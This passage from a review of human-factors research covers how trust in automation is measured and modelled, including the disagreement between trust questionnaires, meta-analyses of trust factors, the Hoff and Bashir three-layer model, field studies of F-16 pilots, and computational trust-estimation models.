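*Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real-world automation system, points out that laboratory participants are usually novices and that the automation they use is typically either on or off, which limits what most experiments can show about the loop. In the real system, operators could step in to force a single decision. Lee and See recognised that reliance is often a matter of degree, but treated it as on or off for simplicity. An operator who overrules one decision and leaves the rest to the system can still see how well it works, so distrust does not necessarily stop the operator from getting evidence that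 could correct it.

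## Measuring trust, and the dispute over whether it is one thing (2000 to 2026)

To test Lee and See's loop, in which trust affects reliance and reliance affects trust, researchers have to measure the two separately. They can observe reliance directly, but they have to infer trust. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) collected 30 ways to measure trust. Sixteen were kinds of self-report, and the rest recorded behaviour or physiology. Researchers most often wrote their own questions for an experiment, in many cases just one, asking how much the person trusted the system.

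### Ratings, behaviour and bodily signals

A single rating takes seconds, so experimenters can ask for one after every trial, as Lee and Moray did. Some have people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. But an operator might mark 40 on a 100-point line because they doubt the pump's accuracy, the competence of its designers or their own reading of the screen, and the rating doesn't show which. A longer questionnaire can separate these doubts. It also interrupts the task, so experimenters usually give it between blocks of trials or at the end, and miss the changes in between.

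Behavioural measures count how often people agree with an aid, switch from their own answer to its answer, or turn it off, so they don't depend on what people can or will say about themselves. These counts are closest to what matters for safety, but they are poor evidence of an attitude. According to the University of Cambridge's *What is trust in technology*, many studies intended to measure trust measure adoption or use instead.

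Eye trackers show how often an operator checks what the automation is doing. Muir and Moray, and later Lee, found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so infrequent glances are some evidence of trust. But a busy operator would also glance less often, regardless of trust. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity are similarly ambiguous, because a difficult task can change them as much as doubt about the automation can. Their advantage is that sensors can record them continuously. Kohn and colleagues thought that brain recordings might get around people's limited insight into their own trust, but found that automation researchers had rarely used them.

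They also matched each measure to a part of Mayer and colleagues' model of trust in organisations. Many questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness, which comes before trust in that model, while behavioural measures record the risk-taking that comes after it. Two researchers can therefore both report a finding about "trust" when neither has measured the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust.

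### Twelve statements from a list of words

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, developed the published questionnaire that researchers use most often. It appeared in a journal in 2000, two years after a US Air Force report on the same work, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). They started from what people take the word "trust" to mean, whereas earlier questionnaires had started from a theory of trust.

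First, seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing. They also sorted 138 words, taken from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, by whether each related to trust. The researchers then added words from the descriptions and removed irrelevant or ambiguous ones to produce a list of 96.

Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Each person rated the words for only one of the two, and in only one context: trust between people, trust in automated systems, or trust in general. For automated systems, the average ratings for trust and distrust correlated at −0.95, meaning that words close to trust were far from distrust. Jian and colleagues concluded that the two are opposite ends of one scale.

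In the last study, 30 people, ten for each context, compared 30 of the words, judging how similar the two words were in each of the 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky". A cluster analysis then grouped the words, joining the most similar ones first and merging groups until only one remained. The researchers chose a point in the merging that gave about as many groups as an earlier analysis had suggested, and turned those groups into 12 statements for people to rate from 1 to 7. Five of the statements are negative, such as that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it, and the rest are positive, such as that the system is dependable or that the user is familiar with it. "The system is reliable" represents a group that also contained honesty, friendship and love.

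The correlation of −0.95 is evidence about words, but it is little evidence about attitudes to a particular machine. People would probably rate "sugar" as close to sweetness and far from sourness, and "vinegar" the opposite, but lemonade is both sweet and sour. Similarly, a pilot could have confidence in an autopilot and still be wary of it.

Jian and colleagues also found similar patterns for trust in people and trust in machines, which they took as support for applying theories of human trust to automation. But loyalty and honour were among the five words that participants connected most closely with trust in automated systems, which is odd if they were thinking of real machines. Participants had no machine in front of them, so they may have relied on the usual meaning of "trust".

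Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed validation. They suggested making a system gradually worse to see whether people's ratings fell along with their reliance on it. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction (2025) judged that the published scale met 6 of 13 criteria (46%). They found no definition of trust, no test of reliability or validity, and no explanation of how Jian and colleagues turned words into statements. The score covers only what the original paper reported, and a scale can work better than its documentation suggests. Later researchers have run some of the missing tests, but relatively few for a questionnaire that has been used for more than twenty years.

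### A questionnaire for Lee and See's three grounds

Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published a different questionnaire in 2000, on trust in computer systems that give advice. They asked experienced computer users what made them trust a computer, then compared the answers with existing theories. Their questionnaire has 25 statements in five groups: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment.

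In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) adapted this scale to Lee and See's three grounds for trust. They used the questions on reliability to measure performance, those on understandability to measure process and those on faith to measure purpose. The first two pairings fit well, but faith is a weaker measure of purpose because a person can have faith in a machine without knowing why its designers built it.

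Answers within each group of questions agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for performance, 0.91 for process and 0.93 for purpose. A high alpha means the questions in a group measure much the same thing, but it doesn't show that they measure trust. Alpha for all the questions together was 0.97, so the three groups also had a lot in common.

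### When behaviour changes without stated trust

Chancey's team used the questionnaire to test whether a warning system's errors change people's behaviour by changing their trust in it. Many researchers had assumed so. They had also assumed that people have separate kinds of trust in a system's alarms and in its silence, and that trust in the alarms produces compliance while trust in the silence produces reliance in Meyer's narrow sense.

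Eighty-eight people flew a simulated aircraft with the help of a warning system. Each person used a version that was 90% reliable and one that was 60% reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms for half of the people and mostly misses for the rest. Half worked under high risk and half under low risk.

The researchers analysed the results with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. In its simplest form:

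indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the change in trust that the errors produce, and b is the change in behaviour associated with a one-point change in trust when the error rate stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra false alarms lower trust by 2 points, and that each point of trust is associated with 6 percentage points of compliance. The fall in compliance that occurs through trust is then 2 × 6 = 12 percentage points. If compliance fell by 20 percentage points in total, the other 8 had some other cause.

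Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. Misses reduced people's reliance on the system's silence, but there was no sign that their stated trust explained the change. A Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that trust was not involved, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, since that can simply mean a study was too small.

Chancey and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two kinds of trust. In their account, trust matters when a person faces an obvious choice and has something to lose. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to choose whether to respond, but silence presents no such choice. Someone who starts checking the gauges more often after the system misses a few problems may never think about whether they trust it.

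Trust was linked to reliance as well as compliance. In the high-risk group, false alarms indirectly affected reliance through the process ratings and compliance through the purpose ratings. Neither path appeared in the low-risk group. This difference fits Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires vulnerability, but it comes from comparing subgroups of an already modest sample.

In a dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) adds that false alarms affected behaviour through performance first, then process, then purpose. The statistics can't establish that order, because the experiment controlled the errors but not the three ratings, so something else could have changed both the ratings and the behaviour. The order is still plausible, since people see what a system does before they form a view of why it exists.

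### Two scales that barely agree

If the Jian and Chancey questionnaires both measure trust in automation, people who score high on one should score high on the other. In 2024, researchers at Old Dominion University, where Chancey had written his dissertation, checked this with data from 129 students, each of whom had taken part in one of four flight-simulator experiments with the same kind of imperfect alarm and filled in both questionnaires.

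The method was factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between answers. If people who call a system dependable also tend to call it reliable, a single underlying attitude may be behind both answers. Such an underlying quantity is a factor, and a question's loading measures how closely its answers follow the factor. In the confirmatory version, which these researchers used, they specify in advance which questions belong to which factor and test how well that arrangement fits. For two questions that each belong to one factor:

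correlation between answers = first loading × correlation between factors × second loading

Suppose a questionnaire has one question about trust and one about distrust, each with a loading of 0.8 on its own factor. If distrust is just the opposite of trust, the two factors correlate at −1 and the answers should correlate at −0.64. If the factors correlate at only −0.2, the answers should correlate at about −0.13.

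The students had rated the alarm more than once, so the researchers used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between students from changes in each student's ratings over time. Otherwise, a few students who rate everything highly could make two questions look related even if no student's answers to them rise and fall together.

The Chancey questionnaire divided into performance, process and purpose, as intended. The Jian questionnaire divided into trust and distrust. The overall link between the two questionnaires was statistically significant but weak. The Jian trust questions predicted all three parts of the Chancey questionnaire, with small to medium effects, but the distrust questions predicted none.

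The choice of questionnaire had already changed the results of some of these experiments. In one, students who did three tasks at once gave the alarm higher ratings on the Jian scale than students who did two, but the Chancey scale showed no such difference. In another, a heavier task load affected trust as measured by the Chancey scale but not the Jian scale.

Researchers therefore shouldn't use the two scales interchangeably. If one study finds that workload lowers trust and another, using a different questionnaire, finds that it doesn't, the second is not a failed replication of the first. Some researchers also base an argument on Lee and See's theory and then measure trust with the Jian scale. Almost half of that scale's questions are about distrust, and those questions had no detectable connection with the three grounds in the theory, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence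 against the theory.

All four experiments used students, a simple alarm and random failures. The two scales might agree better for a system people use every day and whose failures have causes they can discover. A replication at another university would also help, given Chancey's connection with this one.

### Distrust, wording and order

The usual way to score the Jian scale is to reverse the five distrust ratings and average them with the other seven. If trust and distrust are separate, this average can hide large differences. A pilot who has confidence in the autopilot but watches it closely might answer 6 to every question, for an average of 4.3. A pilot with no strong view either way might give every trust question a 4 and every distrust question a 3, for an average of 4.4.

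Other evidence suggests that trust and distrust are separate. Randall Spain and colleagues found distinct factors for them in the Jian scale in 2008, and Sheridan cites a factor analysis by Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which the two might be independent. But in the Jian scale, all the distrust statements are worded negatively and all the trust statements positively. Some people read negative statements carelessly or are reluctant to agree with them, and this alone can make the answers to those statements cluster. Researchers could test this by adding positively worded distrust statements, such as "I feel the need to double-check the system", and negatively worded trust statements, such as "I would not hesitate to leave the system alone".

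The scale also puts all five negative statements first, and a person who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may then be inclined to rate it favourably. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings and that researchers have widely used it without alteration. Shuffling the statements would prevent any effect of a fixed order, but not a bias caused by the wording.

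An experimenter who uses the same questionnaire to compare two alarms can still learn which one people trust more, as long as the positive skew affects both about equally. The skew matters more for calibration, where the experimenter needs to know whether trust is too high or too low. The questionnaire may have inflated an average of 5 out of 7, and even an unbiased 5 has no obvious equivalent in the percentage of alarms that are true.

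### How many parts does trust have?

Newer questionnaires divide trust into different numbers of parts. Heather Wojton and colleagues' Trust in Automated Systems Test, from 2020, has nine questions in two parts, on how well people understand the system and how well it performs. Moritz Körber's scale has 19 questions in five parts, one of which covers the developers' intentions. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's scale was designed for robots and adds moral qualities such as sincerity. People can skip any question that makes no sense for the machine.

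The number of parts also depends on what a researcher counts as trust. In his 2019 paper, Sheridan lists seven attributes. Five are properties of the automation, such as robustness and making its intended actions clear, and the other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user. He argues that which ones matter depends entirely on the machine. For the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, statistical reliability is critical and the rest hardly matter. But a person may return a reliable coffee maker because they can't work out how to use it. If he is right, a total score that weights every question equally will measure something slightly different for each machine.

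However, the separate parts of trust often move together. In Lee and Moray's 1992 work, ratings of predictability and dependability followed the overall rating of trust, and Kohn and colleagues suggest that this is why many later researchers kept only the overall question. A single rating may be enough to show whether a failure lowered trust, but it is much less useful for finding out what to fix.

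### The charge that trust is a folk model

Some critics think better questionnaires would not solve the problem. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors researchers tend to treat everyday explanations as scientific ones, with complacency as their main example. They said that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no result could count against these models, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

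The same objection applies to careless uses of trust. An investigator might say that an operator switched off a controller because he did not trust it, when her only evidence is that he switched it off. Her explanation adds nothing to the fact it is supposed to explain, and no behaviour by the operator could have refuted it. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

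Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended three concepts against critics: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can model it on a computer. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be falsified. They said the critics had caricatured their 2000 framework of four types of automation as "abracadabra".

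The reply is right that claims about trust can be falsified. Chancey's experiment counted against the idea that reliance reflects a separate trust in a system's silence, and Muir's prediction that faith would come last also failed.

However, comparing the two questionnaires gives the critics a better argument than they had in 2004. Measuring trust in several ways supports the concept only if the measures broadly agree, and these two hardly do. A researcher whose prediction fails on one scale can always say that another would have been more suitable. Claims about trust can be refuted only if researchers choose the measure, and explain why it fits the theory, before they see the results.

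Dividing trust into performance, process and purpose partly does what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, because the parts can change separately. In an experiment that Karpinsky and colleagues published in 2018, students monitored gauges with the help of an alarm that was right 70% of the time. A harder flying task lowered their ratings of the alarm's performance and process but left their ratings of its purpose unchanged.

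Similar complaints have continued. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, criticised the growing number of psychological concepts in research on automated driving. In 2022 the engineer Matthew Bolton questioned the use of trust as a concept, and other researchers cite him on how little work exists on the quality of trust questionnaires. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) proposes that, instead of listing the factors that influence trust in AI, researchers treat trusting as something that emerges and that designers cannot build in. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) trace the problems of human factors to a habit of treating people as components of a system.

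Studying performance alone would lose useful information, though it would avoid disputes about questionnaires. For example, two drivers might both leave the steering to the car on a motorway, one who trusts it and one who has doubts but is busy with a crying child. They behave the same way until the child falls asleep and the second driver takes the wheel. An engineer who recorded only the steering would have no reason to expect this, but even a crude question about trust might have given some warning.

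## Pooled evidence and the three-layer model (2007 to 2026)

Many experiments on trust in automation have had only a few dozen participants, and Muir and Moray had six. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to get a steadier estimate than a small study can give. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined studies of how well people performed with imperfect diagnostic aids, and found that an aid was worse than none if it was right less than about 70% of the time. Researchers later used meta-analyses to study what makes people trust a machine, and sorted the possible causes into properties of the machine, the person and the setting.

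### Putting different studies on one scale

One experimenter may measure trust on a 100-millimetre line and another on a seven-point questionnaire, so a meta-analyst first converts each result into an effect size. For an experiment that compares two groups, a common choice is Cohen's d:

d = (average trust in one group − average trust in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread within the groups. If people rate their trust in a reliable robot at 62 out of 100 on average and in an unreliable one at 50, with a standard deviation of 24, then d is 0.5. The average person with the reliable robot trusts it more than about 69% of people trust the unreliable one. For a study that only records whether two things go together, such as age and trust, the effect size is a correlation, r. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large,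 corresponding to r values of about 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4.

The size of d depends partly on what the experimenter chose to compare. Comparing a robot that fails half the time with a perfect one should give a much larger d than comparing it with one that fails 40% of the time. Experimenters can't vary their volunteers' personalities in the same way, and students at one university may be similar to each other. A larger effect for machine characteristics than for personal ones is therefore weak evidence that the machine matters more outside the laboratory.

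### Robots, then automation in general

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gathered 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten had usable correlations and 11 had usable group comparisons. It left out studies of decision aids because robots, unlike decision aids, move around and often look like people or animals. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to all automation, with 16 studies of correlations and 30 of group comparisons. It used the effect size Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples.

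| Factors | Group difference, 2011 (d) | Group difference, 2016 (g) | Correlation, 2011 | Correlation, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Machine | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Person | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Setting | 0.47 | Too few studies | 0.11 | Too few studies |

In the 2011 pooled analysis, the robot's characteristics were much more strongly associated with trust than the person's. The strongest association was with the robot's performance, such as how often it failed, which correlated with trust at 0.34. Its other attributes, such as its personality and how close it was, correlated at only 0.03. The gap was narrower in the group comparisons, where the effect sizes were 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes.

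By 2016 the estimated effect of the person on trust in group comparisons had risen from about zero to nearly that of the machine. The 2011 estimate was unreliable because it came from only two studies, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. Weighting these by sample size gives the reported average of −0.02 only if the second study had about seven of the 202 participants, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. Hancock and colleagues had warned that the weak result for people might reflect a lack of studies, and Schaefer's larger collection suggests they were right.

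The 2011 result for performance is also less certain than it looks. The group difference of 0.71 comes from two studies, and the correlation of 0.34 comes from five, whose results vary so widely that chance differences between samples explain only about 3% of the variation. Hancock and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.43, but if the true correlation varies that much from one study to the next, five studies leave a margin of nearly 0.6 on either side of the average. The size of the effect is therefore in doubt, but its direction hardly is, because many other experiments show that failures lower trust.

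Averaging also hides effects that point in opposite directions. If older people trusted robots more and experienced people trusted them less, the average effect for "the person" could be close to zero even though both age and experience mattered. Almost all the robot studies also measured trust by asking people once, after a single interaction, often with questionnaires that may not measure the same thing.

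The strong average effect of reliability on trust does not appear in every experiment. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People used the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups' stated trust did not differ at any point. The experiment may have missed a real difference in trust, although it did detect the change in behaviour.

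### Newer analyses of robots and AI

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) kept the three categories, widened "environment" to "context", and added several factors that newer studies had linked to trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Properties of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust, so there was now clear evidence that people's characteristics mattered as well as the machine's.

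Some of the factors they found, such as a human-like appearance, can raise trust in an AI system without making it work any better. In *Trust in AI*, a 2021 talk to the US National Academies, Hancock warned that people could use the model to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems". All these meta-analyses show what raises trust but not what makes it appropriate, which Hoff and Bashir and other theorists since Lee and See have also wanted to know. A designer who applied every trust-raising factor in the tables to a poor system would produce overtrust.

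Hancock also called the supply of rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare", with context and teamwork the least studied. Since then the number of studies has grown, and meta-analysts have taken on narrower questions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. This is good news only for designers of reliable systems, since Dzindolet's soldier-spotting experiments had shown that an explanation can also raise trust in an aid when that trust is unwarranted.

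Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 40 studies to examine what trust leads to. People who expected AI to be useful were more willing to use it, and trust and attitudes accounted for the link. The outcome was intention, though, and Patton's work on trust and use suggests that actual choices can be much harder to predict.

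### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, at the University of Illinois, organised the evidence without averaging it. Their 2015 review, which has the same main title as Lee and See's, *Trust in Automation*, covers 127 studies from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, starting roughly where Lee and See had stopped. Hoff and Bashir included a study only if people used an automated system to achieve a goal and the researchers related trust, or behaviour that depends on trust, to another variable.

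They divided trust into three layers and split the last one in two:

| Layer | Meaning | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A person's lasting tendency to trust automation | Culture, age, gender, personality |
| Situational | Trust that depends on the circumstances | Workload, risk, difficulty of the task, type of system; the person's mood, expertise, self-confidence and attention |
| Initial learned | What a person has learned before using the system | Its reputation, experience with similar systems, understanding of how it works |
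| Dynamic learned | What a person learns while using it | Reliability, predictability, usefulness, the type and timing of errors |

A system's design, including its appearance and how much it explains, also affects dynamic learned trust. Suppose a woman rents a car with automated steering. Her wariness of machines in general is dispositional, and the extra nervousness she feels in heavy traffic is situational. She starts with some initial learned trust because a friend recommended the make, and an hour of smooth driving adds dynamic learned trust.

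Age is one factor with experimental support. Julian Sanchez and colleagues had 60 younger and 60 older adults drive a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. Both groups adapted their behaviour to the kind of error the detector made, but the older adults took longer. Older people may therefore come to view a machine much as younger people do, and a short experiment would exaggerate the difference between them.

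Among situational factors, workload can change how much trust matters. David Biros and colleagues reported in 2004 that people with a heavy workload used automation even when they did not trust it much. This fits the earlier experiments on complacency, in which whether people stopped watching the gauges depended more on how busy they were than on how much they trusted the automation.

Appearance is a third design feature that can affect trust. In 2012 Richard Pak and colleagues asked younger and older adults questions about managing diabetes, and gave some of them an aid that looked slightly human. The human look raised trust mainly among the younger adults, but it influenced how much both groups depended on the aid. The older adults' behaviour therefore changed with little change in their stated trust. The study also shows that the layers interact, since the effect of a design feature depended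 on the user's age.

### Does the model predict anything?

The three-layer model mostly sorts findings. A pilot might distrust an autopilot because of her personality, her mood, what she has heard about it or what it did last week, and the model has a place for each explanation. It does not weight these factors, so it cannot predict which would have the most influence if they conflicted. It is still useful as a checklist. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used it as a framework for assessing trust in automated vehicles with a combination of questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals.

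The three-layer model makes some predictions that could prove false. A person's disposition should hardly change during an hour with a machine, while dynamic learned trust should rise and fall with the machine's performance. Disposition and reputation should matter most before the person has any experience with the machine. Hoff and Bashir also expected trust to influence reliance more when people can choose whether to use the automation. A result showing that reputation mattered more after a hundred trials than before the first would be hard to reconcile with the model, but researchers have seldom looked for such results.

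### The same questions before and after

Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had already tested the central distinction in 2008. They asked 255 students to search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an automatic screener available. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using the screener. The two sets of answers related differently to other variables, and Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the first set measured dispositional trust and the second measured trust based on experience.

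Students who were more inclined to trust machines lost more trust when the screener did badly. A designer who recruits only enthusiasts to test a new system might therefore see trust start high and fall steeply after the first failure.

Merritt and Ilgen also found that students formed different impressions of machines with the same characteristics. These impressions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the machine's actual characteristics explained. That figure is probably too high, because the same students rated both the screener's qualities and their trust in it, and the two sets of questions overlap, as Muir's did. The evidence for two kinds of trust is stronger, because the wording of the questions stayed the same while the answers' relation to other variables changed. But the experiment was published during the period Hoff and Bashir reviewed, so it helped shape their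 model and is not an independent test of it.

In a thesis at Michigan State University, Drzakowski ran a similar luggage task with 253 undergraduates. Trust and liking predicted both whether students used the automatic screener and whether they monitored it for errors. Using automation and monitoring it are separate decisions, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* failed to monitor theirs.

### Trust during an automated drive

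The car industry has since become the biggest contributor to research on trust in automation, according to *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (Ingram, 2023). Earlier studies drew heavily on aviation and the armed forces, where participants were often highly trained and shared a strong organisational culture. Drivers are more varied, and most have had no training with automation.

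In 2019 Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University in Germany published two driving-simulator experiments that followed trust through a single journey. They combined Hoff and Bashir's layers with Lee and See's loop. In the combined model, what people learn before the drive sets their expectations, which they then keep comparing with what the car does. Kraus and colleagues remarked that neither of the older models had yet been validated empirically.

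Participants played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself on a motorway, where it could also overtake. The car occasionally issued a take-over request, which asks the driver to resume control because the car is about to reach a limit of its design. The first experiment had 31 participants, with an average age of 24, split into two groups. For one group, the car also malfunctioned halfway through the drive. All participants rated their trust repeatedly.

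Drivers' trust rose while the car drove without trouble, fell after a take-over request or a malfunction, and then recovered. Take-over requests lowered trust even though a well-designed car should issue one when it reaches a known limit. Lee and Moray's operators had shown the same dip and recovery with a faulty pump in a milk plant, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to that setting.

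In the second experiment, some drivers also received information beforehand about why malfunctions happen and how the car responds. Their trust did not dip after the malfunction. This is the best support here for separating initial from dynamic learned trust, because what people learned before the drive changed how they reacted to a malfunction during it.

In Lee's driving study, however, an advance explanation had no significant effect on trust. The two studies differed in many ways besides the explanation, and until someone varies those differences one at a time, it is too early to tell designers that an explanation will protect trust. It is also not obvious that an explanation should protect trust, because some loss of trust is appropriate if a malfunction shows that a car is less reliable than the driver thought.

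### Following a faulty robot

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported an experiment in which 26 people each followed a guide robot to a meeting room. The robot navigated well for half of them and badly for the rest. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed people towards an exit they had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

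All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it perform poorly. In small follow-up studies, the researchers made the robot's failures more blatant. Even when it directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had entered.

These people had fresh evidence that the robot was unreliable, which on a simple reading of the meta-analyses should have lowered their trust and made them less willing to follow it. In the group's own on-screen simulations, people had avoided a robot that had already made mistakes. One explanation is that an emergency leaves little time to weigh the evidence, and a robot with a sign on it looks as though someone in charge has put it there. Hoff and Bashir's model can accommodate this result as a case where the situation outweighed what people had learned, but it did not predict it.

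People can also follow a robot without trusting it. Some may have doubted that the fire was real, or assumed that a university would not let an experiment hurt them, and so seen no risk in following it. Although all 13 people followed the robot, the group was so small that the true share who would refuse could be as high as one in five. The experiment shows that overreliance on a visibly faulty robot can happen easily, but not how often it would happen in a real fire.

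### Fighter pilots and a system that takes over

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a steep turn over Arizona.

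Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when an attentive pilot would already have acted. This keeps needless interventions rare, which matters because false alarms had done much to turn pilots against earlier warning systems.

Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and their colleagues studied what pilots thought of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Test pilots who had flown with a prototype said their trust depended on its performance, its false alarm rate, how well they could see what it was doing and how familiar they were with the manoeuvre. A survey of 142 operational pilots then found that the person, the situation and past learning all influenced trust. In 2017 Ho and colleagues published the first year's results from a longer field study, which used interviews with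 F-16 pilots to trace how their opinions developed.

The pilots generally trusted the system but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. Performance mattered, as the meta-analyses would suggest, but pilots had few chances to see it for themselves. A laboratory participant may see an aid succeed or fail forty times in an hour, whereas a pilot could fly for years without needing to be rescued. Much of what pilots knew came from stories of colleagues whose lives the system had saved. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, they continued to depend on reputation long after a laboratory participant would have moved on to direct experience.

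They also tended to blame faults on the hardware, so they kept their confidence in the system's basic design. This fits Lee and See's prediction about trust that has several grounds. Among British rail signallers who supervise automatic route-setting, understanding of the automation was also a stronger part of trust than its reliability. When everyone uses the same very reliable system, reliability can't explain why some people trust it more than others, even if none of them would trust it if it were unreliable.

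Interviews can't show how large any of these influences is, and pilots who fly with the system every day have reasons to accept it. But interviews can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. The F-16's display includes a cue that shows when the system is about to intervene, and Ho and colleagues found that this cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot might start using it to judge how low it is safe to fly, and so depend on a system that its designers meant to act after the pilot had already made a mistake.

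## Models that estimate trust from moment to moment (2000 to 2026)

A robot that adapts to its supervisor's trust needs an estimate of that trust within seconds. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes teams in which a robot does the work and a human supervisor occasionally takes over. If the robot can detect that the supervisor is losing trust, it can change its behaviour before she stops using it. Supervisors are usually too busy to fill in frequent questionnaires, so engineers have tried to calculate trust from events that a machine can record, such as its own failures and the moments when someone takes over.

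Lee and Moray's equations had already predicted trust one trial at a time. In 2000 Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky simulated complacency with a neural network, a program that learns to turn inputs into outputs without modelling the reasoning in between. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) wanted a model whose steps matched those in an operator's mind.

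### From belief to a change of mode

Decision field theory is a mathematical account of how people choose between two options. Their preference drifts as they think, and they choose when it crosses a threshold. The original theory covers a single choice, but an operator chooses between automatic and manual control again and again, and each choice affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore added an equation for belief. Leaving out random noise, the steps are:

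belief(n) = belief(n−1) + [capability(n−1) − belief(n−1)] / b

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n−1) + s × belief(n)

preference(n) = trust(n) − self-confidence(n)

Capability is how well the automation actually works. The parameter b is 1 when the display conveys capability perfectly and higher when it conveys it less well. The parameter s sets how quickly trust follows belief. Self-confidence follows the operator's own capability in the same way. The operator switches to manual control when preference falls below −θ (theta) and back to automatic when it rises above θ. While the operator can't see how the automation is performing, belief drifts back towards its starting value.

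Suppose a fault cuts the automation's capability from 1.0 to 0.4 while self-confidence stays at 0.8, with s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27. With a clear display (b = 2), trust falls to 0.85, 0.70, 0.59 and 0.51, and the operator takes over on the fourth step. The operator doesn't take over until the sixteenth step if the display is poor (b = 10).

Gao and Lee compared the model with data Katrina See had collected from 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant. Some heard continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time between the two modes. It also reproduced their tendency to spend nearly all of a trial in one mode, because small changes in preference have no effect in the model until preference crosses the threshold.

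These figures describe fit rather than prediction, because Gao and Lee chose the settings partly by searching for values that matched the same data. The fit depended heavily on those settings. In one condition, a threshold of zero reduced it to 6%, and a high threshold reduced it to 4%. The model also needs the automation's true capability as an input. The experimenters knew this because they had planned the faults, but an engineer at a real plant seldom does.

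The model is more useful for comparing designs. In a simulation with no human participants, Gao and Lee compared automation that operators can always observe with automation they can judge only while using it. After a fault ended, the simulated operators returned to the observable automation sooner. This result agrees with Lee and See's loop, and may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but not in others.

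### Trust as a hidden quantity

In 2015 Xu and Gregory Dudek, at McGill University in Canada, introduced the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, or OPTIMo. A robot can't observe its supervisor's trust directly, so OPTIMo infers it from the robot's recent performance, the supervisor's interventions and her occasional reports of gaining or losing trust. It gives a probability for each possible level of trust, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

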